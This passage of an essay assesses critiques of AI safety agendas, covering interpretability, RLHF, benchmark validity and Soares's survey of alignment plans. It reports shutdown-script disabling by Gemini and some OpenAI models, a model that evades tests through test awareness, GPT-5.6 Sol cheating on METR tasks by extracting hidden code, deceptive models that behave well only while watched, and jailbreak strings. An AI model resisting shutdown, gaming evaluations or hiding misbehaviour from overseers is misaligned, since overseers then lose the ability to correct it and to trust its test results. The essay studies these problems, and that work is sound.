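Segerie considered deception the main motivation for interpretability research, and he thought the field was nowhere near detecting it. Hubinger had sorted interpretability tools into eight levels, and only levels seven and eight would help against a deceptive model. Segerie put the field at level two. He also cited Hubinger's worry that there might be no plan to detect. A model could behave well because it has concluded that pleasing its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence, without having planned what it would do if they stopped watching, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

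Nanda had been more hopeful about audits because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to someone inspecting its internals. He said that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to hide a deceptive thought from them. A commenter on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* thought he had the analogy backwards, and that people auditing a powerful AI would be more like five-year-olds trying to read an adult's mind. Nanda later moved towards the sceptics and argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI.

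Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different problem in a comment on the same post. If an audit finds a model is safe, the company could have skipped it. If the audit finds the model is lethal, the company will not release it, but a less careful company may soon build another. Shah therefore preferred to use interpretability during training, when it might prevent deception from developing. A year later he added that he had undersold audits, because if a company is known to audit its models thoroughly, its rivals may feel less need to race.

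### Listing a network's features

Another hope was that researchers could list every feature in a network, meaning every concept it represents, and check that none was dangerous. Segerie thought this plan was doomed because features are not dangerous in themselves. If an auditor finds a feature that responds to guns, the network may be planning violence, or it may be good at recognising weapons in photographs. A network's worrying abilities, such as hacking or detecting when it is being tested, depend on many features working together, and some of those features also make the network useful.

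An auditor also has too many combinations of neurons to check. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons, which researchers call superposition. Even 100 neurons have more than 10^30 possible subsets. Better tools might pick out the combinations that matter, but Segerie complained that researchers still had no precise definition of a feature.

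The field had set itself an ambitious goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the aim as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. A commenter under Segerie's post estimated that such an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if human concepts made it a thousand times shorter than the model. Explanations of far smaller systems were still incomplete. In one experiment on a two-layer network, researchers revised their account of its induction heads four times and could recover 86% of the loss, a measure of how well the network predicts.

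### Popularity and commercial value

Segerie also accused the field of a double standard in interpretability's favour, writing that interpretability's achievements are "consistently graded on their own curve". In 2023, for example, researchers found strings of text that could make leading chatbots ignore their safeguards, and they did so without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspected that the AI safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found the strings by studying those internals. He may be right, but nobody has tested this. A funder could do so by showing reviewers the same result with two different accounts of how researchers obtained it.

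His figures on newcomers are firmer. At the end of the June 2023 session of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, which also brings people into the field, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. The subject was popular with beginners, but that is not evidence that anyone judged it leniently.

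*A rocket interpretability analogy* gives a commercial explanation for interpretability's dominance. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The essay makes sense of this spending by pointing out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Tools for seeing inside a neural network may likewise help AI companies find where it is inefficient. The essay's example is Hyena, a design for faster language models, which its creators evaluated with interpretability benchmarks.

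If this is right, companies had a reason to pay for interpretability whether or not it would ever make a superhuman system safe. But this is hard to reconcile with other evidence from Segerie, who reported in 2023 that practitioners rarely used interpretability tools and that no leading model in production was publicly known to rely on one. A company could have invested in interpretability for its future commercial value, but it had more obvious ways to improve its products. Commenters on the rocket essay suggested other explanations, which its author later acknowledged while standing by most of the essay. One was that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs. Another was that AI companies already have the expertise to evaluate it, which resembles Open Philanthropy's reason for favouring areas its own staff understood.

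### The reply that science does not work this way

Richard Ngo thought Segerie was reasoning about new science in entirely the wrong way. He argued that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to name a practical use for astronomy. Ngo considered interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and for him that was reason enough to recommend it. He did agree that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

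Segerie answered that this proves too much, since someone could defend almost any research by saying that its benefits are unforeseeable. Ngo then said that in a promising field he looks for a deep problem with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. This is a better argument than the one about Galileo because it gives a funder some way to choose between curious people, though no way to decide how many of them to support. Another participant said that people had been making similar promises about interpretability for more than seven years, with too few successes to justify the effort.

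Dmitry Vaintrob later replied to the more sweeping claim that interpretability is unlikely to help in almost any future. In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025), he reasoned that he could refute such a claim by describing one plausible future in which it fails. He considered three objections:

- A network could hide deception so well that no auditor could ever decode it, as a good cipher hides a message. Vaintrob agrees that such networks are possible in principle, but doubts that ordinary training produces them. Nobody can verify every conceivable program either, yet engineers have verified some important real ones.
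- Understanding every neuron would cost too much. Vaintrob replies that an engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable without tracking the vibration of its atoms. If deception is also a large-scale behaviour, and only a few such behaviours are active as a model writes each word, checking for it might be cheap.
- Progress is too slow. Vaintrob has the most sympathy with this one. He compares interpretability to physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters had many new ways to probe atoms but did not yet know which of their discoveries were fundamental.

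Vaintrob does not give any of these hopeful stories more than a 50% chance of being true. He claims only that they justify some fundamental interpretability research, and says they do not make it more important than agent foundations. This is a modest claim, and Segerie had already said that some people should work on interpretability. The two disagree mainly about how promising it is. A few plausible stories, which a defender of agent foundations could also offer, are not enough for a funder to decide whether to pay for five researchers or 200.

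### Two basic-science defences compared

Ngo's reply to Segerie closely resembles the basic-science defence of MIRI's work that Dewey had found unpersuasive in 2017. The examples also overlap, since Dewey mentioned Faraday and Maxwell, and Ngo mentioned electricity. Both arguments are weakened by citing only investigations that succeeded, since a funder would also need to know how often equally curious people discovered nothing important.

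The best reason to treat the two cases differently is that interpretability researchers can find out when they are wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and by altering those activations they showed that the network used this internal board to predict moves. Several theories of how networks learn gave no reason to expect this result. Dewey had looked for HRAD results that applied to existing systems and found none, so a person who doubted MIRI in 2017 and later admired the Othello work could have been applying the same standard to both.

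But the Othello result supports only the early steps of interpretability's theory of impact. It does not show that an auditor could recognise a plan to deceive in a system more intelligent than the auditor.

It is harder to say whether the two defences were also received differently without good reason, because mostly different people judged them. Dewey assessed MIRI's defence for a funder, while Ngo made interpretability's in an online argument. Ngo's doubts about agent foundations in 2018 also concerned where MIRI was starting, not its failure to name an application. By December 2025 he had come to think that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only "robustly good" parts of AI safety, so he is a poor example of someone who accepted the defence from one agenda but not the other.

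Olah would be a more useful example because he advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers in 2016 and made the case for interpretability in 2021. But Open Philanthropy removed the advisers' names from the reviews it published, so outsiders cannot compare what he asked of MIRI's work with what he asked of interpretability.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda's interpretability team originally hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team stopped trying. AI models had begun to do things worth investigating directly, such as noticing that they were being tested. The team was also disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards the original goal, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act on their own.

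Its clearest example of wasted effort is its own work on sparse autoencoders, the main tool for dealing with superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept a person can understand. The rewriting always loses some information, so for much of 2024 the team measured progress by how much was lost. The team designed versions that lost less, but did not know what a smaller loss meant for safety or how small it would have to be.

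The team learned more by testing the tool on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The features were also disappointing for making a model forget things. They did help researchers make unexpected discoveries, such as that models internally distinguish people and places they know facts about from those they do not. The team concluded that the technique was useful but did not justify the field's investment, and gave it lower priority.

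This weakens the contrast between interpretability and MIRI's theorems. The team had the experiments on real networks and improving numbers that theorists are often asked for, but still could not tell whether it was getting closer to its goal. A measurement on a real system is good evidence of progress only if someone has shown that it is connected to the research goal.

Google DeepMind now wants interpretability researchers to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help prepare people for AGI. They should also choose a proxy task, which they can try on current models to check their progress toward that goal. If the North Star is to uncover hidden goals in future systems, for example, one team can train a model to have a secret goal and another can try to discover it. Researchers should try simple methods first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning.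 They may still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time, ideally two weeks. If they have not found a proxy task by then, they can extend the time once before moving on.

Two of the team's examples bear on Segerie's claim that other methods work better. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. They solved the problem without looking inside the network, which is consistent with Segerie's claim. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

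The second example favours interpretability. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become very good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a direction in its activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, as Turner and colleagues had done with simpler ideas in GPT-2-XL. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Subtracting the direction might itself have caused the misbehaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts this. If it did not, the researchers repaired a test that had stopped working by looking inside the model. They found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate method, did no better.

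Doubts about interpretability, a mainstream agenda, did change how its researchers spent their time. Google DeepMind's team credits several earlier critics, including Potts and Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers. But the team imposed the new demands on itself, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its work. Its members could drop sparse autoencoders without losing their jobs or their access to Gemini. MIRI, by contrast, missed out on a larger grant when its reviewers were unimpressed.

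### Whether a proxy task crowds out understanding

Ngo objected to the new approach for much the same reason he had objected to Segerie's critique. He thought the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a theory of change that anyone can state in advance, and asked readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He worried that most of the field no longer even aspired to solve alignment. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that several incremental approaches could determine whether a catastrophe happens. A third commenter noted that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that had created the danger.

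The team accepts that it may miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much that matters. They think that some researchers should keep doing basic science, but that too many already do it because they enjoy it. Whether a two-week limit makes sense depends on how early a good idea shows promise. If only a fifth of the projects that would lead to an important discovery look promising after two weeks, a strict limit would end the other four-fifths. Researchers would then have to start five times as many equally good projects to make up for the loss, which is possible if most projects would otherwise last months.

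The experience of Lindsey's team is evidence that the limit can be too tight. The team spent a month or two exploring what a language model's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal, before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to track it. The researchers came up with practical tests only after that, such as whether strengthening this direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can explore this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find. Most academics don't have that access, so by that reasoning they would have less freedom to follow their curiosity.

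A critic of the pragmatic approach argued in 2026 that it mixes two kinds of success. Researchers can learn something true about how a model works or improve a safety measurement, and either can happen without the other. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but pragmatic researchers have to compete with people who skip it. The critic feared that the surviving projects would be those that improved a measurement, whether or not anyone understood why. For example, one recent tool uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Its creators warn that it can describe things that are not there, and that nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activations.

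Google DeepMind had partly answered this objection by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding. A researcher can make a prediction that would be surprising if their explanation were wrong, and then check it. This covers insights that soon lead to a prediction, but not the kind of slower work Ngo had in mind, which might not produce a testable prediction for years.

The team also says openly that it holds some projects to "higher standards". Researchers who study toy models or very small language models need a more convincing North Star and proxy task than those who study advanced models, because small systems may have quirks that larger ones do not share. The team asks for more evidence because its estimate of p is lower for this work, which is fair if the estimate is right. Theorists usually face the same objection, but here interpretability researchers apply it to others in their field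 who still study real networks.

Some researchers have kept to the older ambition. Within days of the announcement, another post set out *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and David Bau, a recipient of one of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants, responded with *In Defense of Curiosity*. AlgZoo, a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet managed to interpret, came out in January 2026. Google DeepMind's higher standard would apply to almost any project that studied them.

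## Evaluations and RLHF: questions of validity and harm

Critics of interpretability mostly asked how it would make AI safe. The researchers who developed RLHF faced the harsher question of whether their success had brought dangerous AI closer. Evaluators faced a different problem in 2026, when some of their best-known tests turned out to be broken.

### What Christiano had to show

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015, and started building such systems at OpenAI in 2017. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgements would cost too much to collect. This was a demand for tractability, and he and his colleagues met it by making the method work.

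He also argued that simple RLHF was relevant to aligning superhuman systems. He did not expect it to align one, because people may be unable to judge what such a system does, and the system might behave well only until it could safely stop. But the remedies he had in mind, such as debate between AI systems, also train a model on judgements that take a lot of effort to obtain, so he thought somebody had to build the simple version first. He expected few people to listen to warnings about RLHF's deeper failures until they could see RLHF at work.

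Christiano wanted other people's work on RLHF to meet the same demand. He wrote that research "should be justified by an argument that it actually helps address important failures", and he objected to automatically counting progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Some safety researchers thought the field should leave RLHF to AI companies, which would need it for their products anyway.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

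OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in late 2022. It had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to one estimate. If RLHF made ChatGPT a success, the people who developed RLHF for safety reasons also helped start a commercial race.

Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka's own guess was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the money to go more directly towards AGI.

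They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have got a similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on answers that people had rated highly and another with RLHF. Christiano considered the second only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed the training data too. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and had apparently not been through RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

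Christiano's other defence was that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if colleagues had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples from companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

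Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but developing RLHF earlier can add to the harms as well as the benefits. If it arrived a year early, companies had an extra year to sell it while safety researchers had an extra year to study it.

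Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more suddenly once they noticed. Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that safety researchers have made this argument for speeding up nearly every input to AI progress, each time assuming that some other input would limit progress later. Chip supply was the best candidate for this later limit, but companies have since spent enormous sums on it. Many safety researchers now also take seriously that AI may improve itself through software alone, in which case a chip shortage would not have slowed it much.

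The argument was still unsettled in 2026. A commenter under *What just happened?* suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that anyone who drew attention to AGI would have led some people to race towards it. If so, critics need to describe a feasible alternative that would have turned out better. Another commenter thought the world was better off with a leading AI company that worried about AI takeover, and added that little had come out of agent foundations.

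Agent foundations faced questions about harm in the same discussion. Wei Dai, a longstanding participant in these debates, said that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan by 2016. He also argued that MIRI's plan would have failed gracefully, because it began with understanding agency rather than scaling up systems nobody understood. A third commenter asked why real insight into intelligence would not also speed up AI, and Ngo admitted that his argument had a gap there. Critics therefore raised concerns about harm from both agendas, but only RLHF had led to a successful product.

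### Whether RLHF hides misalignment

People reward answers that look good to them, so a model may learn to look good without being good. Its developers may then conclude that they have fixed it. Christiano replied that developers can still train models without RLHF. He also thought RLHF made this failure easier to study, because researchers can train a model on a weak overseer's judgements and have a stronger overseer check the results.

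In 2023, other researchers listed open problems with RLHF, some of which they considered fundamental. They recommended that developers use RLHF as one of several layers of protection and disclose enough for outsiders to audit it.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer questions by searching. The models had already learned to follow instructions and behave safely, but their search queries became more harmful with this training. Penalizing queries that moved towards a "harmful" direction in the model's activations restored the earlier level of safety within 200 training steps. Standard alignment tests do not cover this kind of tool use, so a developer who relied on them could miss the problem.

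*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. RLHF also has a new theoretical defence against the complaint that it serves people badly when they want different things. Earlier work compared the average benefit users get from a trained model with the best average possible, and showed that the gap could become enormous. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse a version that limits the size of rewards, and conclude that RLHF does a decent job by this measure. Their result covers how RLHF averages people's preferences and does not address whether a model will deceive them.

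### What evaluations are for

The usual theory of impact for evaluations is that testers find out whether a model can do something dangerous, and a result above some threshold triggers a safeguard or a legal rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, works this way. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards adapted to each. It judged that none reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

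This chain can break if the company ignores a result or the safeguard doesn't work. But the most detailed criticism is about whether the tests measure what their names suggest.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

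| What the test is about | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI on questions too hard for most people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting automatically generated attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
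| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests were about as closely related to capability as capability tests are. A company could raise its scores on these safety tests by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined were open to it.

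Their example of calibration shows how this can happen by accident. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose one model always reports 50% confidence and is right 50% of the time, while another always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.09, only because the second is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

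A high correlation suggests that developers will improve the property anyway by building more capable models, which lowers the value of extra work on it even if the property is important. Ren and colleagues compared models available by 2024, and the correlations could be different now. They did not test interpretability this way because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Their criticism is partly about relevance, and it supports the complaint that mainstream work is judged leniently. They wrote that people often treat research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, and that this judgment is "often sociological rather than scientific". They were just as critical of alignment theory, which they concluded was a counterproductive guide for research on the safety of machine learning.

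Developers can partly answer this criticism by measuring capability alongside safety. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents acting as alignment researchers had improved models' scores on safety tests while preserving their capability. The best method also did well in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations. But critics could again argue that this work is harmful. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo's complaint that some alignment research is very similar to capabilities research, "especially building automated alignment researchers".

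### The broken coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was the industry's standard test of programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real software projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

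That comes to about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the whole set. If all of them were impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. These flaws could therefore make a model look worse or better than it was.

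OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but audited that too in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because some tests were too lax.

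Others had also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

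These tests measure capability, but OpenAI says such results inform its decisions about safety and deployment. If a test rejects correct work, a company could wrongly conclude that a model is below a dangerous threshold.

### METR's three answers for one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

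When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

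METR found Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that a clean result would be weak evidence of safety. METR thinks that telling a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers do not usually get before a release.

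### Whether use shows relevance

Critics may be arguing about validity and harm because companies and governments have already settled the question of relevance by using evaluations and RLHF. This explanation fits the coding audits well. OpenAI did not ask whether measuring programming ability makes AI safer, because it already used the results in its decisions. The explanation fits RLHF less well, since Christiano had to argue that RLHF was relevant, and Ren and colleagues later questioned whether tests of human preference had much to do with safety. But companies had commercial reasons to keep using RLHF whether or not anyone answered the question of its relevance.

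Supporters can reply that use is evidence of relevance. A method can only protect people if someone adopts it, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for alignment techniques that also make models more capable, because companies will want to adopt them. Its main existing example is RLHF, although it says RLHF probably won't scale.

A company's adoption of a safety method is stronger evidence that the method works when the company would be unlikely to adopt it for other reasons. Suppose a funder gives a method a 10% chance of helping to make superhuman AI safe, and a company would adopt it 90% of the time if it helped and 85% of the time if it only pleased customers. Adoption then raises the funder's estimate to just 10.5%. RLHF is close to this case. Now suppose the method is an expensive test that may force the company to delay a product, and the company would adopt it 40% of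 the time if it helped and 10% of the time if it did not. Adoption then raises the estimate from 10% to 31%.

By this reasoning, evaluations deserve some credit that agent foundations research does not yet deserve, because evaluations are meant to have an impact through somebody acting on the results, and OpenAI does. This credit is only for the results being acted on, not for their being valid. Companies relied on SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured what they were using it to measure.

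## Critics who judged several agendas at once

Most of the critics discussed so far looked closely at only one agenda, so some agendas may have been judged more harshly because their critics were harsher. A few writers have assessed mainstream and unconventional work together, which rules out that explanation.

### The same question for thirteen plans

In 2022, Soares, who was then running MIRI, reviewed thirteen plans or groups of plans for making AI safe and asked whether each addressed what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI's abilities to extend to many new areas at some point, perhaps quite suddenly, but he does not expect its alignment to carry over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution, which shaped people to reproduce, yet people invented birth control. Similarly, an AI that made diamonds reliably throughout its training might later stop making them and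 do something else.

He wrote most of the survey as imaginary conversations with the plans' supporters and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. The table groups his verdicts as he did in his tally.

| Plan | Main comment | Does it address the sharp left turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful | Does not explain how truthfulness would survive the turn | No |
| Train a second system to report what the AI knows | Assumes that most new abilities come from training | No |
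| Split the work among narrow AI services | General systems would end the world first | No, tries to avoid it |
| Find and publicise a training method that produces capable, aligned AI | Adds steps to a solution nobody has | No |
| Train carefully and hope for the best | Offers no specific idea | No |
| Rely on many sets of values being good enough | Does not explain how to give an AI any of them | No |
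| Give feedback based on a perfect objective | Assumes that all new abilities come from training | No |
| Get AI developers or governments to cooperate | Unlikely, and would not buy enough time | No, tries to avoid it |
| Raise genetically enhanced "superbabies" | Probably too slow | No, tries to avoid it |
| Teach AI to extend human concepts to new situations | Worth doing, but shallow | Might help a little |
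| Interpretability | Current researchers aim too low | Might help a little; a far more ambitious version could address it |
| Natural abstractions, Wentworth's theory that different minds form similar concepts | Its key hypothesis is probably false | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Research supported by MIRI | Would take about a century at the past decade's rate | Yes, in part, if it succeeds |

These verdicts are about what a plan would achieve if it worked, which is closer to V in the funding rule than to p. Soares could therefore approve of the natural abstractions agenda while expecting it to fail. He said he would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas like it. If each had a 1% chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. He counted only four or five such agendas,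 which would lower that chance to about 5%.

### Whether theorists got more credit

Soares set out three conditions that interpretability would have to meet, and he doubted all three. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn, the AGI would need a design that people could aim at a goal of their choosing, and the tools would have to provide enough understanding to aim it. Research supported by MIRI faces similar conditions, because a theory of minds also has to fit the AGI that somebody builds and help people aim it in time. Soares admitted that the theorists would probably be too slow, but he did not discuss whether their theories would fit that AGI. He wrote only that clearing up confusion about minds might shed "some light on the hard problems".

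Soares was also more demanding with Stuart Armstrong, whose company was testing ways to make image classifiers ask for help with ambiguous pictures. Soares asked him for an example of such research that would help with the sharp left turn. Armstrong described how a system might update its goals as its understanding of the world changed, and argued that after years of work on the problem, experiments were now more useful than more philosophy or mathematics. Soares still could not see the connection. It was fair to ask how the work was relevant, but the survey contains no comparable exchange with Scott Garrabrant or Vanessa Kosoy, two of the theorists he favoured. He said in advance that he would be especially cursory about them.

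Soares was otherwise generous to interpretability. He wanted more people to work on it and thought its most ambitious version was slightly more likely to succeed than natural abstractions. He also rejected a largely conceptual plan, associated with Christiano, for a second system that reports what an AI knows. He did not assess provable safety at all, so he was not simply rewarding mathematics. One commenter complained that the survey had left out an agent they had designed, which provably would not try to kill everyone if its designers set one parameter high enough. They conceded that nobody could run it in its current form. Another commenter thought the survey strengthened the case for formal proofs, because a proved property might survive the turn.

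Soares's verdicts line up with MIRI's grants. He disclosed that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly every researcher he thought was doing original work that would help with the problem if it succeeded. He said it was therefore no coincidence that he felt more positive about them. The survey doesn't show whether MIRI funded these people because he already thought they were working on the right problem, or whether he judged them kindly because they were colleagues.

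One of the people behind the truthfulness plan objected to the question itself, saying the plan was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped it would build institutions that could help society deal with harder problems later, and attract talented people who were not otherwise thinking about alignment. They also said they could not yet see the hard part clearly, and worried that anyone who worked on it too early would miss the point. Open Philanthropy gave university researchers credit for indirect benefits like these, but Soares's question does not count them.

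Other commenters argued about whether current systems are a useful guide to more human-like ones. Soares had compared tools for reading an AI's knowledge to brain scans that can decode vision in mammals but cannot follow a human's thoughts about topology. A reader pointed out that scientists trying to understand the human brain spend much of their time studying animal brains. A defender of Soares replied that a deep understanding of simpler systems would not be useless, but that people would have very little time to solve the new problems once a more human-like system existed. If so, experiments on current models deserve some credit, though less than they would if AI changed gradually.

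### A critic who started from machine learning

Aschenbrenner started from the opposite belief, that alignment is a machine-learning problem, but his 2023 essay was still hard on almost everyone. He expected RLHF to fail on superhuman models because people would not be able to judge their answers. He compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before it is switched on. He thought the closest thing to a plausible plan was to extend RLHF step by step, with AI systems helping people supervise other AI systems, but he found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better.

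Aschenbrenner objected to mathematical work for a different reason. Christiano had moved on to "heuristic arguments", an attempt to explain a network's behaviour formally enough to predict when an unusual input will make it do something extreme. Aschenbrenner described this as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs", and was sceptical because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by intuition and crude tricks. He was even more doubtful about MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was too far removed from real machine-learning systems.

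Aschenbrenner judged mathematical approaches by the history of deep learning, but he did not judge the alignment field as a whole by its record. He considered the field's lack of progress almost no evidence that alignment was too hard, because so small an effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He did not extend this argument to theorists, but MacDermott makes it for agent foundations, where the effort has been even smaller.

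He mainly asked that experimental work be promising. His example was a recent paper that prototyped a way to detect, without human labels, whether a language model was being honest. He said the style of the work excited him more than the specific result. Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, had helped him write the essay.

Deep learning's record is a legitimate reason to give experiments a higher chance of success. But that record comes mostly from making systems more capable, where researchers could usually measure whether a change had worked. Aschenbrenner defined his problem as aligning systems whose behaviour people can no longer reliably check. The record is least informative about that problem, so it cannot justify judging theorists and experimenters as differently as he did.

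One of Alexander's readers applied a stricter rule to everybody, arguing that people, companies and countries want incompatible things, and that anyone who thinks AI can be aligned with human values in general should have to show that it is possible. This argument passes his check for consistency because it exempts no method.

### Counting the listed critiques

Arb Research listed critiques under many of the agendas in its 2025 review, which allows a rough count. The figures below include every item that follows the word "Critiques" in an agenda's entry, except critiques of companies. Items repeated in the same row of the table count once.

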